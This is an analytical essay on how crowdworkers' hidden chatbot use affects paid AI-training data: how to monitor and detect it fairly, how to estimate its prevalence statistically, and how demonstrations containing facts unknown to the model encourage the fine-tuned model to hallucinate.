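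On MTurk, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for 51 people and got worse data. About 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Seven people's records had no keystrokes, which suggests that they had altered or switched off the page's scripts. At least 27.5% may have used a chatbot anyway, including one who answered a question about an ideal dinner guest with 72 words on the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace. That share is lower than the 84% on the unrestricted page, but the usual signs of chatbot use were missing and many of the remaining answers were useless. Blocking copying and pasting might work better on a platform with more conscientious workers.

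Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it. *When an AI Judges Your Work* also left it enabled in its captioning experiment, because the researchers thought a restriction might prompt people to look for ways around it. Demonstration writers have honest reasons to paste, such as quoting a source or moving a draft from a word processor. If the requester asks them to draft in the editor provided and mark quotations, a long unmarked paste becomes stronger evidence of chatbot use.

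### Monitoring the writing

Workers seem to paste in text less often when they expect a person to judge their work. In the captioning experiment, run on Prolific in November 2024, 208 people each described 20 pictures and could win a dollar for each description that ranked in the top 30%. Those who expected ChatGPT to judge their descriptions pasted text into 20.1% of them, compared with 10.4% for those who expected a graduate student.

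Automatic review is much cheaper than human review. ChatGPT graded all the descriptions for $11.67, plus a day of programming, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. The human review cost about $1.56 per description, more than many crowd tasks pay the writer. A requester who can't afford this could have people read a random sample and tell the writers about it. It is unknown whether this would discourage pasting as much as full human review.

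Knowing that researchers study chatbot use doesn't seem to have the same effect. Workers in the Veselovsky experiment who knew about such research were no less likely to use a chatbot.

Software can record keystrokes, pastes, tab switches, screenshots or the whole screen. WULab's guide advises collecting only metadata about input patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive information. It also warns that methods based on IP addresses need a careful check against EU data protection rules. Xu and Malkin did save what people typed, but they disclosed this on the consent form and paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. They call screen recording a last resort.

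Screenshots are the most troubling of these for contractors who work from home. The screenshots that exposed workers in the *New Scientist* interviews showed the names of folders on their desktops, and similar images could as easily show medical letters or bank statements. Some of the contractors Cox wrote about read real ChatGPT users' conversations, which can contain personal information, and any screenshot taken during that work makes another copy of them. Logging only the box where the worker writes avoids both problems.

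Heavy monitoring may also reduce effort. Dickinson and Villeval found in 2008 that effort fell once monitoring passed a certain level. Prolific also advises researchers against adding their own checks on typing speed or on whether the page stays in view, because these checks wrongly flag fast typists and people who work from notes.

### Bans and penalties in AI-training work

One of the documents Cox obtained about projects for OpenAI guides contractors who review other contractors' work and have to catch AI use. These reviewers may not use AI to review or write comments, including Grammarly and AI translation, and may not use detectors such as GPTZero, which the document calls unreliable. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and must not explain their suspicions, since a worker who knows the clues can hide them better. According to the contractors, the clues include repeated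 words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and very fast work. One contractor called AI use "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed immediately.

It is hard to say how well this works because nobody outside these companies knows how many AI users the reviewers miss. Enforcement is much weaker on research platforms. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot answers, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, but 13 took no action against workers. Six kept the answers in their data without a label. Xu and Malkin think Prolific's complex rules on rejecting work, which protect participants, also lead researchers to report too little. In the chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined, researchers nearly always paid for assisted submissions, even where the instructions banned AI.

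A rarely enforced ban loses its effect as workers learn how rarely anyone gets caught. For the $1 answer with $50 of future earnings at stake, using a chatbot stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 1.5%. A new worker who thinks it equally likely that the vendor catches one chatbot answer in ten or catches none would at first estimate the risk at 5% per answer, which is high enough to discourage use.

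The worker then hears that colleagues have submitted 20 chatbot answers without being caught. A vendor who catches one in ten would miss all 20 only 12% of the time, so the worker should now put the chance that the vendor is vigilant at about 11%, and the risk of being caught at 1.1% per answer. Using a chatbot has become worthwhile for the worker, although the rules and the penalty are the same.

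The ban still influences people who would follow a rule for its own sake. It has the least influence on people who care only about the money, who may well use chatbots the most. For them, early and frequent checks with modest consequences are likely to work better than occasional dismissals. A reviewer who is 80% sure that a worker used a chatbot may let the answer pass if the only penalty is dismissal, but might readily ask the worker to write the next few answers on a video call.

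Direct evidence on penalties may be available soon. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a randomised trial among survey participants that varies pay, bonuses, preventive tools, and sanctions for AI use.

Even perfect enforcement would stop only one shortcut. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose at random between a model's answers or deliberately picked the worst, to sabotage the training. A reviewer looking for chatbot text would not catch this.

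### False accusations

AI-text detectors are especially likely to wrongly flag people who write in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The detectors were nearly always right about the American essays, but on average they labelled about 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. The detectors relied largely on how predictable the wording was, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to write more predictably.

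Newer detectors seem to do better. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service trained detectors on essays from the GRE, its graduate admissions test, and reported in 2024 that the detectors showed no bias against non-native speakers. According to WULab's guide, which cites a 2025 working paper by Imas and Jabarian, Pangram seems to outperform other commercial detectors. Neither result covers a vendor's workers answering a particular set of prompts. A requester can test a detector for that use by running it on answers that second-language writers produce under observation. Even a small false-positive rate matters, because when few people cheat, a large share of those flagged will be innocent.

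Human judgement isn't a safe replacement. Xu and Malkin had two raters read every answer in their survey, and the raters suspected six participants whose logs showed no sign of chatbot use. Most of the six were on Prolific, where chatbot use was rare. OpenAI's contractors can be wrongly suspected too, and they are also banned from using grammar and translation tools, which matter most to people working in a second language.

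The rule against explaining suspicions makes it harder for accused workers to defend themselves. A vendor can still offer a fair hearing without revealing its clues. It can show the worker the answer in question, ask how they wrote it and what sources they used, and watch them answer a similar prompt. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict can then decide.

It also helps to decide separately what to do about a suspicious answer and what to do about the worker. If a requester pays for the answer but leaves it out of the dataset, a mistake costs $1 in the running example. If the vendor dismisses the worker, the same mistake costs that person $50, so dismissal should require stronger evidence. Of the 44 researchers who found chatbot answers, 25 excluded them from their data, while fewer rejected submissions or blocked workers.

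### Letting workers use a model openly

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating. Some of it resembles looking something up. One participant in the captioning experiment, given a picture of a woman using a white umbrella while photographing a cupcake, asked ChatGPT what the umbrella was for and apparently wrote the description without pasting. Chatbot help can also improve the work by the requester's standards. The summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the key terms, compared with 31.2% for the others, and human graders gave higher marks to captions with pasted text.

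*When an AI Judges Your Work* also tested a way to encourage disclosure. When the researchers asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 of 208 said yes. They then offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would classify any of the participant's captions as AI-generated, and 29 predicted that it would. The 29 included half of the 26 people who had pasted into nearly every caption, and 13 who had never pasted. Some of those 13 may have retyped chatbot text, but others may have expected a false alarm, so the second question doesn't measure chatbot use directly.

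Pay largely determines whether disclosure works. If a disclosed chatbot answer earns less than a handwritten one, workers have a reason to hide their chatbot use. If it earns the same, all workers have a reason to use a chatbot, and the requester pays the handwritten rate for chatbot text. The requester can avoid this by offering two separate jobs. One pays people to write without a model, at a rate that compensates them for their time and for some observation. The other pays people to find and correct mistakes in a model's draft that the requester supplies.

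Supplying the draft also lets the requester choose the model and record which one wrote it. This can matter legally, because some AI companies' terms forbid customers from using model output to train competing models.

Some research projects allow participants to use AI for part of the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes paying 424 experienced fact-checkers on Prolific £15 an hour. They could search with AI tools but were not to rely on them exclusively, and the page blocked copying and pasting. It is hard to tell from an answer whether its writer relied only on AI. Participants spent an average of about three minutes on each item, which leaves little time to check a chatbot's claims against other sources. A requirement to link a source for each important claim would be easier to verify.

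Checkers can take shortcuts too, since approving a draft unread is the quickest way to finish. Requesters can't be certain who wrote a paragraph, but they can catch this shortcut more easily by planting known errors, such as a changed date, in some drafts and seeing whether the checker corrects them. A careful checker who finds four planted errors in five has only about a 3% chance of missing half or more of ten, while someone who never reads the drafts will miss them all. The errors must resemble the model's real mistakes, or workers will learn to look only for the planted kind.

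Corrected model drafts keep much of the model's wording and structure, so they are a poor choice when the requester wants examples of how people write. In a language that the model writes badly, a good writer may also need longer to correct a draft than to write from scratch, and the job should pay enough to cover the time either takes.

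## Auditing a delivered dataset for AI-written text

A requester can estimate how much of a delivered dataset is AI-written without knowing who wrote any particular answer. The method is to run a detector over the dataset and correct for the detector's mistakes, which the requester first measures on answers of known origin. The audit has six steps:

1. Collect answers that people certainly wrote and answers that chatbots wrote, all to prompts from the dataset.
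2. Train or choose a detector, and use some of the known answers to set the score above which it flags an answer.
3. Run it on the rest of the known answers. The share of AI-written answers it flags is its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of human-written answers it flags is its false positive rate (FPR).
4. Run it on the delivery and correct the flagged share.
5. Compare the number of flags between workers.
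6. Decide what to do with the flagged answers.

### Collecting answers of known origin

Answers from before ChatGPT's release are the safest human examples, but few requesters have any for their own prompts. Requesters can collect new ones in supervised writing sessions. Recent web text is a poor substitute. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had written or edited.

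Old text may also give too low a false positive rate for recent writing. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people now use more of the words chatbots favour, so a detector may flag human writing from 2026 more often than human writing from 2019. Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages from before 2022, but their model allowed the error rates to change afterwards.

The known answers should match the delivery in kinds of prompt and writers' first languages, because a detector's error rates depend on both. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) give a good example of how to build the AI-written half in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They paired each human text with texts on the same topic from seven language models, and prompted each model in six ways, from a bare request to repeated rounds of self-criticism. They also removed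 giveaways such as "Certainly!".

A classifier can also learn to measure length instead of style, since chatbots tend to write longer answers. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) avoided this by pairing each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count.

### Choosing a detector

One option is to train a classifier on the known answers, as Veselovsky and colleagues did for their summaries. Xia and colleagues confirm that such classifiers lose accuracy on other kinds of text, as do Baidya and colleagues. That may be acceptable for an audit of a single dataset, but workers can also switch to a chatbot whose output was not in the classifier's training data.

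In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT, and set each AI-text detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a given version caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same developer's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

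When the researchers flagged every abstract that at least one of 23 detectors flagged, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

A requester can use a general detector without training it, and vendors advertise almost perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.76% overall accuracy for GPTZero. Independent tests support the claim that Pangram rarely flags human writing. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

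Newer results are better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Gemini had only a written prompt and the text to judge, so a requester can now do the same with an ordinary language model. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram. One of the researchers works at Pangram's parent company, but the results hardly favour Pangram over the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

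The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They tested different versions of Pangram, and Nakajima and Mizuno tested only rewritten human abstracts, which are harder to recognise than text a model wrote from scratch. An answer that a worker pasted from a chatbot is more like text written from scratch.

Standards differ on whether human text lightly edited by a model counts as AI-written. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, any human text that had passed through a model counted as AI prose, even though the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. The leading models labelled 77% to 81% of these edited texts as AI prose. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. If a requester's rules allow grammar correction, a detector that catches every edited answer will flag work that followed the rules.

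An audit should also measure error rates for "mixed" labels separately. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted too.

Software can also rewrite AI text to make it look human. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, compared such rewrites with human originals on the same subjects. At thresholds that flagged 5% of the human texts, the best of five detectors caught 57% of the rewrites and the other four caught 5% to 20%. The comparison didn't include Pangram or the leading language models. All 11 commercial rewriting tools in the study changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one,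 so fact-checking may expose some answers that a detector misses.

None of these tools works well on very short answers. *LLM-DetectAIve* (Abassy, Elozeiri and colleagues, 2024) accepted only texts of 50 to 500 words because accuracy dropped sharply below 50 words. Most of the InstructGPT demonstrations would have fallen below that minimum.

The requester also has to choose a threshold, because default settings can be far off. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows that Fast-DetectGPT, an open detector, wrongly flagged 23.2% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. Binoculars, another open detector, had a false positive rate close to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that its official threshold flagged almost no AI text. The requester can use known human answers to set a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate, then use known AI answers to measure how much AI text the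 detector catches at that threshold.

### Correcting the flagged share

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, meaning the true share of AI-written answers, and $f$ the share that the detector flags. Some flags are correct and the rest are false alarms, so

$$f = \pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to scientific papers, using a false positive rate measured on papers from 2020 to 2022.

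Suppose a detector with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 2% flags 12% of a delivery. The estimated share of AI-written answers is $(0.12 - 0.02)/(0.85 - 0.02)$, or about 12%. The correction barely changes the figure here because the detector wrongly flags about as many human answers as it misses AI-written ones. If it had flagged 3%, the estimate would be 1.2%, and if it had flagged 40%, the estimate would be 46%.

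The estimate is only as good as the two error rates. If a requester measures them on $n_h$ human and $n_a$ AI-written answers and then runs the detector on $N$ delivered answers, the standard error of $\pi$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_h} + \frac{\pi^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_a}}$$

With 10,000 delivered answers, 200 known human answers and 200 known AI-written answers, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 10% to 14%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which is estimated from only four wrongly flagged answers. Checking 1,000 human answers instead of 200 would narrow the margin of error from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4. Putting the same effort into checking more AI-written answers would be wasteful.

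This formula treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same writer resemble each other. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, resampled whole papers and recalculated the error rates each time. A requester can likewise resample whole workers, keeping each worker's answers together.

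The correction also assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on the delivery as on the known answers. If the known answers were casual and the delivery is full of formal legal prose, the true FPR might be 6% instead of 2%. The 12% flagged would then mean a prevalence of 7.6%. Estimating prevalence separately for each kind of prompt, then averaging the estimates weighted by each kind's share of the delivery, reduces this problem.

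A wrong TPR can distort the estimate more. Suppose the FPR is 1% and workers produced 12% of a delivery with a chatbot as unfamiliar to the detector as Muse-Glimmer was, so the TPR is 3.8%. The detector will flag about 1.3% of the answers, and a requester who believes the TPR is 99% will estimate the prevalence at 0.3%. For this reason, Nakajima and Mizuno advise retesting a detector with every new model release, on older models as well as the new one.

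Flagged answers can hint at which chatbots to include in the check. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. It did much worse on texts from other companies' models and attributed nearly all of those from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic.

### Why a flag can't identify a culprit

A requester can have an excellent estimate of the total and still be wrong about most of the flagged answers. The chance that a flagged answer is AI-written is

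$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 answers and the same detector, with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 2%.

| AI-written share | AI-written answers flagged | Human answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 198 | 85 of 283 (30%) |
| 12% | 1,020 | 176 | 1,020 of 1,196 (85%) |
| 40% | 3,400 | 120 | 3,400 of 3,520 (97%) |

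In the first row, the correction formula recovers the true 1% exactly, although 70% of the flags are wrong, because it subtracts the expected number of false alarms. This doesn't require identifying which flags are wrong. Punishing every worker who submitted one of the 283 flagged answers would mostly punish people who wrote their own.

With the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini, about 99% of the flags would be right even if only 1% of the texts were AI-written. But in a separate test on recent news articles, the leading models flagged 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human, though some of these may have been AI-written. If the false positive rate on a requester's own data were 0.5%, only about two-thirds of the flags would be right at the same prevalence.

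### Looking for concentration by worker

Counting flags per worker gives much stronger evidence than any single flag. Suppose 50 writers each supplied 200 answers and the detector flagged 1,196 of the 10,000. If six writers used a chatbot for every answer and the others never did, the six would have about 170 flags each and the others about four. If all 50 used a chatbot for 12% of their answers, each would have about 24. Replacing the six writers might solve the problem in the first case, but the second case would suggest a problem with the pay, the deadlines or the instructions.

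A single flag is almost no evidence against someone who submits many answers. With a false positive rate of 2%, an honest writer with 200 answers has a 98% chance of at least one false flag. Only about one in 400 such writers would get more than ten by chance, so a requester could look more closely at anyone with more than ten.

Even that many flags don't prove chatbot use, because false positives also cluster by person. Someone with a plain, predictable style might have a false positive rate of 10%, which would produce about 20 flags in 200 honest answers. The requester can test this by running the detector on answers that the same person wrote under observation. People who use a chatbot only occasionally are harder to find. A writer who used one for ten of the 200 answers would have about 12 flags, hardly more than an honest writer could get by chance.

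### Evidence other than the text

Paste logs are probably the most useful evidence besides the text, but nobody can reconstruct them after delivery, so the requester has to ask for them in the contract. Typing rhythm might expose some people who retype a chatbot's answer instead of pasting it, since people tend to pause and delete when composing. Rilla and colleagues suggest recording the time between key presses, use of the backspace key, and attempts to paste on pages that block it. Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in the keystroke timings from their survey.

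Switching between browser tabs is weak evidence of AI-written text. Xu and Malkin flagged everyone who switched at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, and this agreed with their main test for 79.9% of participants. But the main test had cleared 77% of participants, so flagging nobody would have agreed with it almost as often.

Researchers rely on completion time more than they should when looking for AI-written text. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot answers listed unusually fast work as a sign. The same number mentioned an AI-like writing style, and only five had used a detector. Chatbot users may be no faster than anyone else, as in Xu and Malkin's survey, but very fast work is still a good reason to check an answer, whether or not a chatbot wrote it.

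Leftover interface text is convincing evidence of AI use, but it is rare. One participant in Xu and Malkin's study pasted an answer that contained "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in ChatGPT's interface, but deleted the words before submitting, so they appeared only in the paste log.

Punctuation may be a weaker sign of AI-written text. Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, registered an experiment with about 450 participants to test whether straight quotation marks, alone or mixed with curly ones, reveal pasted chatbot text, but the registration includes no results. Applying this test to demonstrations looks risky because people typing in a browser usually produce straight quotation marks too, and the software that exports the dataset may convert all quotation marks to one kind.

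Similar answers from different workers to the same prompt may also suggest chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot answers to one question had an average similarity of 0.535, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.347 for the others. Sixteen of the 46 suspected participants named a scientist when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, compared with one of the other 153. Similarity is less useful when the instructions prescribe a structure, because honest writers' answers will also be similar. If each prompt has only one answer, the requester can compare it with several chatbot answers to that prompt.

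A second kind of evidence helps only if its errors have different causes from the first's. At 1% prevalence, a flag from the detector in the table raises the chance that an answer is AI-written to 30%. If the answer also shows a paste pattern that occurs in 60% of AI-written answers and 3% of human ones, and the pattern is unrelated to the detector's mistakes, the chance rises to about 90%. A second text detector would usually add less, because it may misclassify the same writers' answers. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial version of Pangram out of their estimate because its errors were too similar to those of the open version they already used.

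### What to do with flagged answers

Most of the 44 researchers in the survey excluded the chatbot answers they found, 12 kept them with a label, and 11 set them aside for separate analysis. Some did more than one of these. These were research datasets, so the choice usually affected a published finding rather than a model's behaviour.

Dropping a flagged answer makes sense when $p\,h > (1-p)\,v$, where $p$ is the probability that the flag is right, $v$ is the value of a human answer to the dataset, and $h$ is the harm an AI-written one would do in training. At 1% prevalence, where $p$ is 30%, the harm must be more than 2.3 times the value. At 12%, where $p$ is 85%, the harm need only be more than about a sixth of the value.

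Dropping flagged answers can also bias the dataset. If the detector tends to flag people who write in a second language, fewer of their answers will remain. This matters most when the requester commissioned the data to cover a language or style that models handle badly. In that case, having a person review each flagged answer is safer than deleting them all automatically.

Rewriting the flagged answers costs more but leaves no gaps in the dataset. Replacing all 1,196 flagged answers in the 12% example at $1 each would cost about $1,200, plus the cost of monitoring the writers. Writers should work from the prompt alone, because if the original worker only rewords the flagged answer, the result may pass the detector and still be the chatbot's answer.

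Labeling a suspect answer leaves the requester free to choose another option later. The requester can store each answer's detector score, the detector's version, the date and a pseudonym for the worker, then score everything again when a better detector appears. Velutharambath and colleagues advise comparing results before and after filtering. For demonstrations, this means training one model on all the answers and another without the flagged ones. Training a third model after removing the same number of answers at random shows whether any difference comes only from having less data.

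Keeping AI-written answers is reasonable when the requester wants correct content and doesn't care who worded it, as long as someone checks the facts and the chatbot's terms allow it. Of the 120 researchers who gave an opinion, 61 described situations where some use of a language model would be acceptable, and 14 said it never would be.

If the requester drops the flagged answers, running the same detector again gives no information about the rest, because every answer it can recognise is already gone. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents, points out that, in general, no correction can recover the true rate from a detector that flags nothing. The requester has to estimate the remaining share from the original figures instead. In the 12% example, the detector missed 180 AI-written answers, which would make up about 2% of the 8,804 answers left.

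## What a model learns from demonstrations shaped by pay and review

Even a dataset with no AI-written answers contains the habits that pay and review encouraged in its writers. Writers may bluff when they don't know the answer, pad answers to reach a required length, reuse templates or cite sources that only look right. Researchers have studied bluffing far more than the other habits. It also depends least on incentives, because a model can learn to answer without knowing from an honest expert's demonstrations as well as from a bluffer's.

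### When the writer knows more than the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023 how a correct demonstration can teach a model to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. Berkeley News released the lecture as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. In his example, reported by the news site The Decoder, a demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the writer correctly answers *Solo*. This teaches the model to give answers it knows if it picked up the fact in pre-training, and to answer anyway if it didn't. The writer usually can't tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of what the model knows.

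Goldberg (2023) restates the argument and points out that two things can happen when the model lacks the fact. It can memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm or good. Or it can generalise, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, and learn to make up plausible answers.

Leo Gao had made a broader version of the argument in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. People act on information that the model can't see. Write $h$ for that information, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer. The model's best prediction of what the writer will say is then

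$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid x)$$

Sampling from a model trained on these demonstrations is equivalent to drawing a fact $h$ according to the probability the model assigns it, then answering as though the model had read $h$. Suppose a writer looks up the year a small museum opened, and the model assigns equal probability to four years. Its loss is lowest when it answers with each year 25% of the time and never answers "I don't know", because writers who look up the year don't write "I don't know". The model will therefore name the wrong year three times out of four, as confidently as the writer named the right one.

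Conversely, a model that knows more than the people who wrote its demonstrations learns to say it doesn't know when it could have answered. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They had the base model answer short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, 170 times each. They classed the 36% of questions that the model never got right as unknown. Then they built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, always paired with the correct answer.

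The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned all of them, and it did worse on new questions. A simple equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

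Here accuracy is a percentage, and $K$ and $U$ are the learned known examples and learned unknown examples, each as a share of the dataset. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on question types absent from the training data. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained only on unknown facts and tested the model on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. It got 95.6% of them right when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

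They also took a dataset of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions instead of 100%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Across all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, which would be a good tradeoff for many uses.

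The experiment used one model and answers a few words long. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on questions that the base model could answer rose to 93% early in training and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data contained no new facts.

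They then asked whether the model had learned a habit of answering even when it didn't know the answer, as Schulman's argument suggests, or whether new facts were interfering with similar old ones. They taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had only codes. A million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while a million about places with codes lowered it by at most four. A general habit of answering should have done similar damage in both cases.

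Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is the main cause. I think this holds for the errors they measured, which were on questions the model used to get right. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer, which the experiment doesn't cover. The model might also have learned to guess only about things that look like codes. Either way, interference has a practical fix. A penalty for drifting from an early snapshot of the fine-tuned model cut the loss from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

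The study closest to paid demonstrations, *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), used 3,468 real English prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a conversational dataset written by volunteers. One model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, then answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. By this test, about a fifth of the factual claims were unknown to the base model.

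The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the same prompts. The three training sets had the same 302 refusals and started from the same 1,777 answers, differing only in the factual claims left in those answers. The researchers tested the models by asking for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, and checked each claim automatically against Wikipedia or web pages.

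| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported (biographies) | Claims supported (other subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 of 500 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 of 500 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 of 500 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose other answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. Requesters may therefore gain little by adding some "I don't know" answers to a dataset full of unfamiliar facts. A dataset in which half the factual claims were unknown to the model also did about as much damage as one in which all were, so removing only some of the unknown claims may not help much. The experiment used only one base model and didn't hold the number of claims per answer constant. The more cautious model also made fewer correct claims in total and sometimes refused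 questions it could have answered.

### What incentives add

Nothing in these experiments depends on money. Gekhman's training answers were correct, and OpenAssistant's writers were volunteers. Pay and review matter only on prompts where the writer doesn't know the answer:

| Who knows the answer | What an honest writer does | What this teaches the model | What a bluff would teach |
|---|---|---|---|
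| Writer and model | Answers | To use what it knows | (no need to bluff) |
| Only the writer | Answers | To answer without knowing | (no need to bluff) |
| Only the model | Admits ignorance | To hold back what it knows | To contradict what it knows |
| Neither | Admits ignorance | To admit ignorance | To answer without knowing |

Suppose a dataset has 60 prompts that the model can't answer. The writers know the answers to 40 of them and bluff on half of the other 20. The model is then trained on confident answers to 50 of the 60, or 83%. If better review stopped all the bluffing, the model would still be trained on confident answers to 40 of the 60, or 67%.

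Paying writers to do research can make this worse. If they looked up the answers to 15 of the remaining 20 prompts and admitted ignorance on the other five, the model would be trained on confident answers, all of them true, to 92% of the prompts it can't answer. Bluffing isn't better, because it also teaches the model falsehoods. A requester who pays for research should ask writers to save the passages they relied on, and include those passages in the training prompt so that the model learns to answer from a text in front of it. Gao thought that giving a model everything its demonstrator knows would be impractical in general, because people leave so much unsaid, but looked-up facts are easier to supply.

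### Padding, templates and sources

Some evidence suggests that the choice of demonstrations affects how much a model asserts. Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on Tülu 3, a much larger public dataset. On the biography test, the model trained on OpenAssistant answers made about 28 checkable claims per person, compared with about 16 for the Tülu 3 model. Roughly 35% of each model's claims were supported, so the OpenAssistant model made about 18 unsupported claims per biography and the Tülu 3 model about 10. OpenAssistant's page for writing answers had a progress bar that encouraged length, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to the bar. A minimum length or a per-word rate would probably make a model assert more, though this is an inference.

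*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites 2024 research in which fine-tuned models, when asked unfamiliar questions, imitated the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training data. A template phrase that writers use when they are stuck may therefore spread to the model's answers to hard questions in general. If writers say that "experts disagree" whenever they can't find an answer, the model may say so about matters on which experts agree. A requester who can read only part of a delivery should start with the hardest prompts, since those answers probably have the most influence on what the model does when it doesn't know.

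Citations raise the same problem as facts. A writer who must supply a source that nobody will open can attach any that looks real. Even a genuine citation can mislead the model, which can't open the page and may learn only what a citation looks like. According to Becker and colleagues, Thulke and others found in 2025 that a model stayed closer to the documents it was given after they removed training examples with answers unfaithful to their documents. This shows that bad sourcing in demonstrations carries over to the model, but I know of no experiment that traces the bad sourcing to the writers' pay.

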